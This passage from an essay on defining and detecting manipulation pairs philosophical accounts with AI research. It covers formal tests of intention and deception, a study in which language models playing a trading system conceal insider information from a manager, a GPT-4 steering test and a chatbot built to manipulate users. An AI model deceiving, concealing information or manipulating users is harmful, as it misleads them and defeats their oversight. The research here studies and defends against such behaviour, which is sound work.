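The politician fails the first condition, since she would have kept using her arguments even if they had revealed nothing, as long as they still won votes. Klenk adds the second condition because he thinks the first is not enough. He imagines that the only way to influence Mr Spock is to send him written proofs, which always reveal reasons to him. The first condition alone would imply that nobody could manipulate Spock, which seems wrong to Klenk. It isn't obvious that the second condition helps, though, since any proof would meet it too.

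Klenk's account easily covers Joan, because she can be careless without intending anything in particular. It may also cover too many people. Someone who smiles at a clerk to get better service probably hasn't considered whether the smile reveals reasons. Klenk can accept this, since he thinks lovers and parents often manipulate harmlessly, but anyone who uses his account to find objectionable manipulation will need a further test to exclude the harmless cases. The accounts may also disagree about Ana. Mills and Noggle would say she isn't manipulating Dana, because she is sincere. For Klenk, it would depend on whether she mentioned the crashes to help Dana judge the risk or would have said anything to keep Dana off the plane.

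### The same-words argument

The example of Ana and Ben supports an argument against identifying manipulation from words alone:

1. Ana and Ben send the same words to the same person in the same circumstances.
2. Ben is acting manipulatively and Ana is not.
3. If the words alone settled whether a message was manipulative, two identical messages would both be manipulative or neither would be.

So the words alone don't show whether a speaker is being manipulative. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle argued along similar lines against defining manipulation by a list of tactics. A vivid description of starving children can be an honest moral appeal or a way of playing on someone's feelings, and psychological conditioning can be therapy or brainwashing. He thought the difference depended on the direction in which the influencer meant to move the other person, which no list of tactics could capture.

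The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion matters less than it seems. One reply is that real investigators seldom have just one message. Ben may have told his sister that flying is perfectly safe, or asked a mutual friend how to keep Dana in town. A longer record would then distinguish him from Ana. This is a good practical reply, and people usually catch manipulators this way, but it depends on Ben having been careless. If he has told everyone that he is afraid of flying, his whole record may look just like Ana's.

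Even a long record may not show what a speaker believed and intended. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. Noggle pointed out that an observer could tell whether Smith acted manipulatively only by knowing how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected his words to have. People can sometimes work this out for a friend or spouse but rarely for a stranger. Noggle therefore doubted that blame and punishment were good ways to discourage manipulation, and preferred encouraging people to examine their own motives.

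Another reply is that, even if the whole argument is correct, words can still be good evidence of manipulation. Suppose 5% of the messages on a platform are manipulative, and a certain phrase appears in 30% of those and in 3% of the rest. Among 10,000 messages, the phrase would appear in 150 of the 500 manipulative ones and 285 of the 9,500 others. About 34% of the messages with the phrase would be manipulative, nearly seven times the overall rate. The phrase would help a moderator decide what to look at first, but if a program flagged every such message, about two in three flags would be wrong.

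A more sophisticated program might use a language model to describe what each speaker seems to want before classifying the dialogue as manipulative or not. The annotators of MentalManip had to make a similar guess when they judged who stood to benefit from a dialogue. This extra step could help the program detect clues it would otherwise miss. But if its only input were the message about the crashes, it would have no basis for treating Ana and Ben differently.

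The remaining reply rejects the second premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna and Cass Sunstein use an objective standard, which depends on whether the influence introduces a mental state or reason that really is faulty. If three crashes are no reason to be afraid of flying, Ana and Ben are both trying to give Dana an unwarranted fear, and both may count as manipulative by this standard. This result has some appeal from Dana's point of view, since Ana's message could frighten her just as much as Ben's.

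But the objective standard has odd results when a speaker is wrong about the facts. If Dana's airline turned out to be dangerous, her fear would be justified, and Ben would not count as manipulative under the standard even though he was trying to trick her. Anne Barnhill suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently, sometimes judging by the speaker's standard and sometimes by an objective one. Even under the objective standard, Ben's words alone wouldn't be enough to identify manipulation, because an investigator would need to know how dangerous flying is instead of what Ben believes about it.

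### Intention without a readable mind

Noggle's advice to examine one's own motives doesn't help with a chatbot or a recommender system, the software that chooses what a platform shows its users. Researchers have instead defined a system's intention by what it would do if its situation were different. The same idea works for people. If Ben moved his party to the week after Dana's trip, he would no longer bring up plane crashes, but Ana would still send her warning.

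Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, introduce their test of intention with a gardener, Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. She wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. The test also separates intended results from side effects. When Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, the fire destroys Alice's car too. He would give up the plan if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would go ahead even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

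Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already given a mathematical version. They assume that an agent assigns probabilities to what might happen and a number, called utility, to how good each result would be. The agent intended an *action* if it had at least one alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. Intending to affect an *outcome* is more complicated. Suppose the agent does *a*, and let *O* be one or more things that *a* affects. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if some alternative *a′* satisfies

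EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it)

where EU is expected utility. In other words, once the agent is sure of getting *O*, it has no further reason to prefer *a*. *O* must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would satisfy the inequality. Without this requirement, the definition would count side effects as intended.

In their example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Ignoring the risk of prison, Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing, so he gets 100 if he plants the bomb and 0 if he doesn't. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get 100 either way, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still have to plant the bomb to get 100, so her death is a side effect.

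Now suppose each death is worth 50 to Louis. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get 50 without the bomb and 100 with it, so he would still plant it. He would also plant it if only Sibella were going to die anyway. Under a test that fixed one death at a time, he would therefore count as intending neither. He has no reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths are certain, so the definition treats the pair together, and under it he intends to affect both.

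The intention an investigator finds can depend on which alternatives they consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Similarly, if a chatbot uses a guilt trip to sell insurance, comparing the guilt trip with silence would show that it is a way to make a sale. Comparing it with an honest sales pitch would show more about why the chatbot chose guilt.

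To define intending one *particular* outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a requirement that the outcome be the best one possible, which Ward and colleagues found to be a fault. Suppose a recommender system scores points for viewing time, and its best possible result is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, which it can't bring about. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system counts as intending the user to watch only in cases where the user falls asleep. Ward and colleagues' definition corrects this by counting the system as intending the user to watch only in situations where its choice of video determines whether the user watches.

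Their recommender can keep someone watching either with videos that match the person's tastes or with addictive ones. Both strategies score equally well, and by the same test both aim to get the user to watch. So to show that a system is manipulative, an investigator has to find out how it pursues its aim as well as what the aim is.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law to define several kinds of intent. A system *directly* intends a result if it aims at the result, foresees that its action can cause it, can observe or infer it, and could have acted otherwise. The system also intends anything it must bring about to achieve an intended result. If a chatbot directly intends a sale and can make it only by making the customer feel guilty, it also intends the guilt. *Oblique* intent covers side effects that the system considers almost certain. Someone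 who blows up a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends to kill the passengers, even if he would be glad for them to survive.

Oblique intent could be useful in assessing chatbots and recommender systems. A system might keep people online by showing them alarming news, even if their anxiety doesn't help keep them there. Ward and colleagues' test would then treat the anxiety as a side effect, but under Ashton's definition the system would obliquely intend the anxiety if it was almost certain to follow and the system's own model predicted that it was. Ashton's definitions also apply to failed attempts, because intention in his sense doesn't depend on success.

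One part of Ashton's definition of direct intent seems too broad. Because aims can be hard to establish, he allows an investigator to infer that a system aimed at a result whenever it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause that result. He defends this by saying that courts do the same when they infer intent from conduct. But Bob could have left his garage alone, which would have been less likely to destroy Alice's car, so by this rule he directly intended to destroy it. The rule therefore largely removes the distinction between aims and side effects.

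### The same signal from a strong army and a weak one

Deception involves beliefs as well as intention. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) define it using a structural causal game, a diagram of how the players' choices and other facts affect one another, together with probabilities and payoffs. Under their definition, S deceives T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S doesn't believe it. They also define belief by behaviour. A player believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it seen that the claim was false.

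In the main example, S is an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which it is, but T doesn't. S either defends its position or retreats. T sees the move and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

S does best by always defending. T's best response is to attack only an army that retreats, because nine out of ten defenders are strong. The payoffs below show why S defends and what would change if T were certain not to attack.

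| | S's points for defending | S's points for retreating |
|---|---|---|
| Strong S, T attacks only if S retreats | 3 | 0 |
| Weak S, T attacks only if S retreats | 2 | 1 |
| Strong S, T certain not to attack | 3 | 2 |
| Weak S, T certain not to attack | 2 | 3 |

A weak S defends in order to prevent an attack, since it would retreat if it were safe from one. T believes that S is strong, since it holds back as it would if it had seen that S was strong. This belief is false, and S doesn't share it, because S would defend whether it was strong or weak. All three conditions hold, so a weak S that defends is deceiving T.

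T sees exactly the same thing when a strong army defends, but in that case T's belief is true and nobody has deceived it. As in the same-words argument, the signal alone can't distinguish the two senders. Someone who could guarantee S's safety and see what it did next could tell them apart, because a strong S would go on defending and a weak one would not.

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that checks every possible state of the game and rejects deceptive strategies while S is learning. In both of their small games, S learned the best honest strategy. They also tested a method that removes S's influence on T's decision during training. It prevented deception too, but in the second game S could score only by telling T something useful, so S learned nothing under that method. Checking every state is feasible in games this small but, as they acknowledge, might not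 be in realistic ones.

### Experiments on language models

An investigator can easily change one fact in a conversation with a language model and see whether it still says the same thing, which is seldom possible with a person. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana first, it stopped hinting, but when the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. By their test, the model intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

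They also showed how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had translated the text to teach the user about explosives, because it refused once he already had the knowledge. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous, so the researchers had changed the model's impression of the user as well as the one fact they meant to change.

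Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran more controlled experiments on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Because both models' weights are public, he could measure how strongly each model favoured an answer before it produced one. In one experiment, a model played Alpha, a trading system that had traded on a secret tip about a merger. Someone then asked whether Alpha had received non-public information before the announcement. Amy, the manager who would receive the report, already knew about the tip in some versions but not in others.

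If a model conceals the tip to mislead Amy, it should have less reason to do so when she already knows. Both models did prefer concealment more when Amy didn't know, Gemma by 33 percentage points on average and Qwen by 13. The size of the difference depended heavily on wording. When the question was phrased positively, it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but when the question was phrased negatively, it was only 8 and 1. The direction was the same each time, but an investigator who had tried only the negative wording with Qwen might have concluded that Amy's knowledge made no difference.

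Shkolnikov also told some versions of Alpha to maximise quarterly returns, and varied whether concealing the tip protected the profits or forfeited them. If the models were pursuing the profits, this instruction should have made them less willing to conceal the tip when concealment forfeited the profits. Instead it made them slightly more willing, by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. The models might have been playing the part of a ruthless trader without weighing up the profits. But they did poorly on checks of whether they had registered the payoffs in these conditions, so the experiment doesn't settle whether they were pursuing the profits.

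His other results bear on whether anyone could infer intentions from a transcript. In one test, he showed the models a factual record, asked a question about it, and let a random selector choose between the true and false answers. It chose the false one about 53% of the time, although the models usually preferred the true one. A reader would have seen a false statement that neither the model nor the selector had favoured. Ordinary language models also choose their words partly at random, so a single false or misleading sentence is weak evidence of what a model prefers.

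Asking a model about its motives doesn't solve this problem. Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no particular choice can have existed yet. When he later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten options. When he put a specific secret choice in the text beforehand, they named it correctly in all 160 cases in one version of the test. A chatbot asked why it flattered a user may likewise make up its explanation on the spot.

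To find manipulation in Mills's sense, researchers would also have to change what the speaker believes. If Ana became convinced that flying was safe, she would stop mentioning crashes, but Ben is already convinced and mentions them anyway. A third kind of speaker would say the same thing whatever he believed. Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true. In an experiment, an indifferent speaker should keep making the same claim when his evidence changes. But a speaker who failed to notice the new evidence would also repeat the claim, so repetition alone wouldn't show indifference.

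Shkolnikov stresses that none of his experiments shows that a deceptive aim belongs to the model itself. The aim could have come from the prompt or the training data. He compares this with a person who reads out a misleading script that someone else wrote. Where the aim came from matters for deciding whom to blame and predicting what the model will do under other instructions. It matters less for deciding whether an influence is manipulative, because a salesman who adopts his employer's dishonest aim still has that aim.

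### Manipulation that nobody designed

An AI system can influence people in ways its designers never planned. Carroll and colleagues therefore set aside what designers want and describe manipulation along four axes. They don't claim that a definition must use all four.

| Axis | What it asks | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Does changing people increase the system's reward in training? | A causal diagram with a path from the system's actions, through the person, to its reward | It is often unclear how to draw the diagram |
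| Intent | Does the system behave as if it were planning how its actions serve a goal? | Whether it adapts to keep its influence when its situation changes | Researchers don't agree on a measure or a threshold |
| Covertness | How unaware are people of the way the system is trying to change them? | Interviews, or tests of how well people understand the system | People can be mistaken, and asking can suggest the answer |
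| Harm | Does the influence leave people worse off? | A comparison with how they would have changed without the system | Someone has to decide which changes are bad |

An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulative behaviour. A system may never discover that manipulation would help it meet its objective, and an untrained one could produce a manipulative message by chance. Carroll and colleagues think intent would help to separate such accidents from a consistent strategy. A definition without intent might label a system manipulative because of one harmful act that it tried at random while learning. But a definition that includes intent is hard to apply until researchers agree on how to measure intent.

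They describe several ways a system could learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. Language models can imitate the manipulation found in the novels and websites they learn from. Developers also train models to give answers that human raters approve of, and a wrong answer can win approval by sounding authoritative. A recommender system rewarded for engagement may learn to promote posts that make people angry.

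The evidence that this had already happened was modest when Carroll and colleagues wrote. Social media companies have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that their systems had been promoting them. But Carroll and colleagues note that such posts may also spread because of how people share them and what they want to read. Outsiders could rarely check, because the companies controlled access to the systems and had little reason to publish embarrassing results.

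Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) proposes replacing the requirement that manipulation be intentional with a requirement that it be non-accidental. YouTube's recommender system has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but it keeps people on the site non-accidentally because it optimises for engagement. The new requirement can therefore apply to both people and software. It doesn't by itself identify manipulation, since a system that optimised for how much its users learned would also meet it.

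The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps whichever sells the most. The algorithm could easily arrive at a design that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen it. Someone who thinks manipulation requires conscious intention must say the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, which many people find hard to accept. Others say that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". On Klenk's account, it can manipulate in the full sense, because nothing in the process checks whether a design helps customers see their reasons.

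The encyclopedia also suggests tracing the manipulation to the designer, who may not have taken enough care to prevent it. An investigator who took this view would need to know what the company tested before release and what it did when a test revealed a problem, neither of which a screenshot of the website would show.

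## Manipulation defined by its interference with reasoning

A company's test records might show how careful its designers were, but not how the website affected its users' thinking. Many philosophers define manipulation by that effect. They often say that manipulation "bypasses" reason, a phrase that can stand for at least three definitions:

- *Hidden influence:* A manipulates B if A influences B in a way that B isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.
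- *Non-rational means:* A manipulates B if A influences B's decision by something other than reasons that B can weigh.
- *Impaired reasoning:* A manipulates B if A leads B to think, feel or decide badly, even if B is reasoning the whole time.

The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version of the hidden-influence definition in 1981, and Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave the best-known version in 2019. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the idea of non-rational means with Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Anne Barnhill, Massimo Renzo and, more recently, Noggle have defended versions of the impaired-reasoning definition.

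These definitions classify ordinary cases differently. For example, a teenager openly nags her father for a new phone, or tells him that a father who loved her would buy it. An applicant wears a smart suit to a job interview. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) describes Jones, a presidential candidate who quotes scripture to attract religious conservatives although he is very sceptical that God exists. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) describes a woman discussing abortion with a man named Bob. She gives him only accurate and relevant reasons for her pro-choice view, but leaves out some true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him into rejecting that view.

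| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Non-rational means | Impaired reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open nagging or guilt trip | No | Yes | If the father gives in against his own judgment, or feels guilt he doesn't deserve |
| Suit at an interview | Only if the interviewer doesn't notice its effect | Yes | Only if the interviewer reads too much into it |
| Scripture from a sceptic | Yes | Doubtful, since voters draw conclusions from what he says | Yes, since voters wrongly think he shares their faith |
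| True but one-sided evidence | Yes | No | Disputed |

### Influence the target doesn't notice

The hidden-influence definition fits gaslighting, misdirection and the framing of medical statistics, all of which work better on people who don't notice them. Nagging is the obvious problem for the definition, because the father almost certainly notices that his daughter is trying to influence him and how she is doing it.

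Some defenders reply that the manipulator's intention is what has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend. But the teenager who nags for a phone is open about wanting one. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's methods make the intention deniable. According to the encyclopedia, this may not help, since nagging would work just as well if the teenager couldn't deny what she was after.

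A defender could also say that nagging is pressure and not manipulation, or that hidden influence is only one kind of manipulation. Both replies are consistent, but the first conflicts with how most people use the word "manipulation", and the second means that hiddenness no longer defines manipulation in general.

Even where the definition works well, whether it applies to a message depends on who receives it. An experienced shopper may know that the countdown timer on a website restarts whenever the page reloads, while her grandfather doesn't. Whether he "couldn't easily become aware" of the trick depends on what he knows about websites, so the same timer could manipulate him but not her.

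### Non-rational means

Taken literally, bypassing reason means that the target's reasoning plays no part. Gorin borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic named Beth into working harder. They replace her values with new ones. None of the tactics that Irving might try on Tonya resembles this.

Jones expects voters who hear him quote the Bible in his campaign to conclude that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him. If he thought they couldn't draw this conclusion, he wouldn't bother quoting it. Gorin concludes that manipulation doesn't have to bypass reasoning, because Jones's plan depends on voters reasoning.

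A looser version of the definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, whether or not the target also reasons. Wearing a suit to an interview would then count as manipulation, because a suit worn for one day is very weak evidence of what the applicant is like at work. Showing people graphic pictures of car crashes to discourage texting while driving would also count, even when they already know the risk.

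Defenders can accept this result and use "manipulation" as a neutral word, so that the suit is a harmless example. But then they need to explain what makes other examples objectionable, which was the original question. Alternatively, they can treat some emotional appeals as rational, so that fear of a real danger counts as a response to a reason. This seems right about the crash pictures, but they then need a way to tell appropriate emotions from inappropriate ones, and a theory that provides one is already close to the impaired-reasoning definition.

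### Reasoning that goes wrong

Gorin tested several versions of the idea that manipulation subverts reasoning without bypassing it, and rejected them all. He began with active interference, in which the manipulator creates a state of mind that prevents the target from thinking properly. For example, a man who doesn't want to go to a play sets off his companion's compulsion to check the stove, so they turn back and miss the play. Politicians might also frighten the public before proposing a security law.

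But some manipulators only exploit an existing flaw. In another of Gorin's cases, a 90-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, wants an expensive treatment that her doctor considers futile. Nine in ten patients survive it. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that one in ten does not. He chooses this wording because he knows it will put her off, and she refuses the treatment. He has plausibly manipulated her, although he hasn't created a state of mind that stops her from thinking clearly.

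A broader version, which covers this case, is that a manipulator prevents the target's reasoning from serving its function, which is to help her achieve her own aims. Ms Jackson wants every chance of a longer life, and the wording led her to give one up. Gorin's counterexample is Jacques, who has long believed that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, presents the best available arguments against God's existence. They convince Jacques, and he kills himself. Gorin counts this as manipulation, although Jacques's reasoning worked as it should, given his beliefs.

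One could reply that reasoning should lead people to what they really have reason to do, and that Jacques had no good reason to die. Gorin answers that manipulators can use good reasons too. Suppose a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months' time. To win her trust, he gives her only sensible advice and sound arguments until then, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating her all along, even though her reasoning worked properly and she was better off for his advice.

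A defender might say that the friend did make a mistake, because she thought he was advising her for her own sake. This reply saves the definition but makes it very broad, since people often give good advice partly to be liked, and few of those they advise know all their motives. Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it damages the target's reasoning. This view is close to that of Klenk, who looks for carelessness in the speaker, and the speaker is again the main source of evidence.

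Others still think damage to the target is essential but describe it differently. For Barnhill, a manipulator directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically or probably not in her interest. The condition about interests makes it unclear whether some helpful trickery counts as manipulation. Suppose Tonya is tempted to return to an abusive partner, and Irving exaggerates how much her friends would despise her for going back. He gives her a false belief, but it probably serves her interests.

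Renzo's definition has no such condition. He thinks manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Tonya has good reason to stay away from her partner, but if she stays away only because of what Irving told her about her friends, she does the right thing for the wrong reason.

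Noggle's Mistake Account, which he defended in a 2025 book, defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. One aim of the account is to explain what trickery and pressure have in common. When Iago deceives Othello, the mistake is a false belief. When a teenager nags her father into buying a phone, the mistake is *akrasia*, acting against one's own better judgment. The father still thinks he shouldn't buy it, but he does so to get some peace.

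This solution is neat, but it makes the verdict depend on whether the father acted against his own judgment, which only he may know. If he decides that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone, he hasn't made that mistake. On Noggle's account, the daughter's nagging then didn't work by inducing it, although her words and his purchase are the same. The encyclopedia notes that Noggle's claim about akrasia may not convince everyone, and cites Cohen as a critic.

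### True evidence from one side

Breakey calls the abortion example "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

- The speaker is trying to persuade the listener of a claim.
- She sincerely believes that the claim is true and justified.
- She knows of a true piece of evidence that the listener might take as important evidence against the claim.
- She deliberately leaves it out because she fears that it would mislead him.
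- He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

This case counts against the non-rational-means definition, since the speaker uses only reasons, but it fits the hidden-influence definition well. Breakey says the strategy fails a "sunlight test", because it can't work if the listener understands and consents to it. If the woman told Bob, "I know some facts that you would find relevant, but I'm not going to mention them," he would probably ask what they were. The political theorists Dowding and Oprea similarly propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is.

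Whether Bob ends up reasoning worse matters under the impaired-reasoning definition. The woman would deny that he does, because she thinks the missing facts are a distraction and Bob is more likely to reach the truth without them. Under Noggle's 1996 account, which uses the speaker's standard, she isn't acting manipulatively. A defender of Renzo's view could answer that Bob was trying to weigh everything relevant and that she interfered with his effort, even if his conclusion was correct. A defender of the Mistake Account could say that Bob wrongly believes he has heard both sides. These replies are plausible, but they assume that people ought to judge for themselves what is relevant, and the woman apparently disagrees.

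Breakey's last condition makes the setting important. A juror knows that the rules of evidence keep some information out of court, and a customer expects a salesperson to dwell on a car's good points. Neither is a victim of rational manipulation when the speaker leaves something out, even if a transcript of the sales pitch would look much like one of advice from a friend. Breakey also exempts speakers who don't have time to say everything and choose the arguments they consider best, though this excuse becomes weaker as the conversation gets longer.

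### Which reasons, and by whose standard

Before an annotator can label Ms Jackson's case under the impaired-reasoning definition, somebody has to decide which reasons count. The doctor's wording led her to a bad decision judged by her own aims, since she wanted the treatment and it usually works, but it may have led her to a good one judged by what is best for all the patients who need scarce resources. Two annotators who agree on the facts and the definition could therefore give different labels if one considered her aims and the other considered everyone's needs. According to the encyclopedia, there are several other kinds of reason, including moral and prudential ones, and accounts of this type are hard to evaluate until their defenders say which they mean.

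They also have to say whether a belief or emotion is faulty by the speaker's standard, as in Noggle's 1996 account, or by an objective one, as in Hanna's. An annotator who receives no instructions will probably use her own standard. The writer Sarah Skwire criticizes George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for something similar in *Phishing for Phools*, their book about manipulative marketing. She suggests that they saw manipulation in choices that seemed irrational to them, and that this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Whether or not her criticism is fair, annotators could easily do the same, for instance by assuming that anyone who buys lottery tickets must have been tricked.

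This definition also requires comparing how the person reasons with and without the influence. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* describes Noggle's view as concerning attitudes that conform less closely to the speaker's norms than they otherwise would. If Ms Jackson was already too frightened of surgery, the doctor's wording might have made no difference to how well she reasoned.

### Telling people about the influence

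One version of the hidden-influence definition can be turned into an experiment. Alan Strudler wrote in 2005 that it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes a person's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". If an influence works this way, telling people about the chain should remove the effect. A researcher can expose all participants to the same influence, tell a randomly chosen half about the chain, and compare the two groups' behaviour.

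This prediction doesn't follow from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition. They require the target to be unaware of the influence, but the influence needn't work *because* she is unaware. An influence could be hidden from most people in everyday life and still affect those who know about it.

Default options seem to influence people even when they are told about them. A default is the option people get if they don't choose another, such as a box that is already ticked. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which medical treatment someone would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers told some people about the default beforehand. They told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still influenced people's choices.

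Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found something similar in a 2018 laboratory experiment in which participants could give money to climate protection. A high default raised the amount they gave. Telling them that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both made no significant difference.

By Strudler's clause, these results are evidence that the defaults were not manipulative, because they worked on people who knew about them. This makes sense if people treat a default as a recommendation or can't be bothered to change it. But someone can know that defaults influence people without noticing that this one has influenced her, so the disclosures may not have made everyone aware of the whole chain. The disclosures may also have reduced the effect by too little to be statistically significant.

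Disclosure made a much larger difference in a recent experiment with a chatbot. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the model might push them toward high-risk decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics from an existing taxonomy, PUPPET.

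Each participant sent seven to ten messages to the same manipulative chatbot, but 238 of them also saw warnings from an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed them a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged each later reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click a tagged reply to see which words used the tactic, what the tactic was called, how it might be working on them and what hidden aim it might serve.

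Before and after the conversation, participants rated the truth of a statement about their topic from 0 to 100. Those without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, and those with warnings moved an average of 3.3 points. After the researchers adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

This is good evidence that the warnings reduced the chatbot's influence. It fits Strudler's prediction fairly well, although some movement probably remained, since the reported standard error puts the average shift in the group with warnings between about 0.4 and 6.2 points. The study can't show how much of the original 15.3 points depended on people's unawareness, because no group talked to a neutral chatbot to show how far an ordinary conversation would have moved them.

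Besides making people aware of an influence, the warnings explained why each tactic might work and what harm the hidden aim could cause, which gave participants new reasons to reject the advice. Smith and colleagues say they can't attribute the result to any one part of the interface. A simpler warning, such as "this chatbot is trying to influence you", might have had a much smaller effect.

### Would the warnings have weakened honest advice?

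Participants might have resisted the chatbot because the warnings helped them see what was wrong with its advice, or because the warnings made them distrust whatever it said. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both groups talked to the manipulative chatbot, and no one received honest advice.

Some of the other ratings look like general distrust. People who saw the warnings rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale), which was accurate. But they also rated the chatbot as less capable, by about half a standard deviation, although both groups used the same chatbot. The warnings did little, however, to reduce trust in AI assistants generally. That trust fell in both groups by the end of the study, and only the belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell significantly further among people who had seen warnings. The researchers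 took these ratings after telling everyone about the manipulation, which may have hidden other differences.

A better test would compare honest and manipulative chatbots, each with and without warnings. Suppose honest advice moved people 15 points toward a well-supported belief without warnings and 14 points with them. The warnings would then protect people from manipulation while barely weakening good advice. If honest advice moved people only 3 points with warnings, people would just be learning to ignore the chatbot. Strudler's prediction would still appear to succeed, even though the honest advice had never depended on anyone's unawareness.

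Researchers would have to decide what the warnings on honest advice should look like. A perfect detector would rarely tag an honest reply, so most of its users would see only the initial notice. Testing a realistic detector, which would make mistakes, would mean putting false tags on some honest replies. DISARM avoided false tags because its chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice, so no detection was needed.

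Warnings can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned that an adviser was biased felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. If a guilt trip worked as well or better after being disclosed, that would show only that its effect didn't depend on being hidden, not that it was rational persuasion.

### Do beliefs follow the arguments?

The impaired-reasoning definition suggests another kind of experiment. If people are responding to reasons, strong arguments should persuade them more than weak ones. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read strong or weak arguments for the same conclusion, while keeping everything else the same. The larger the difference in persuasion between the groups, the more people are responding to the quality of the arguments. If both groups are persuaded equally, something other than the quality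 of the arguments is persuading them.

In 1983, the psychologists Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and David Schumann published an experiment of this kind with 160 students and an advertisement for a made-up razor. Some students saw strong arguments, such as the results of tests against other razors, while others saw weak ones, such as that the razor came in various colours. The endorsers were either famous athletes or ordinary Californians. The researchers also varied how much the students had at stake. Some expected to choose a razor as a gift at the end and believed this one would soon be on sale locally, while the rest expected to choose a different kind of product.

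The students then rated the razor from −4 to 4. Among those who expected to choose one, strong arguments produced ratings about 3 points higher than weak arguments, and famous endorsers made no reliable difference. Among the others, strong arguments added only about 1 point, and famous endorsers added about as much.

The same advertisement therefore affected people differently. Those who had a reason to pay attention responded mostly to the arguments, while the rest were also influenced by the celebrity's fame, which is poor evidence of a razor's quality. Someone who read only the advertisement could see its weak arguments and its celebrity, but could not tell which would affect a particular reader.

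This design has the same problem as the definition, because someone has to decide which arguments are strong. Petty and colleagues chose their arguments by asking other students how persuasive they were. Their results therefore show that attentive readers were moved by what similar readers found convincing, which may not be the same as a good reason. Researchers could instead vary whether a claim is true, but this is a fair test only if the listener has some way to check. Otherwise, even an excellent reasoner will believe a false claim that looks identical to a true one.

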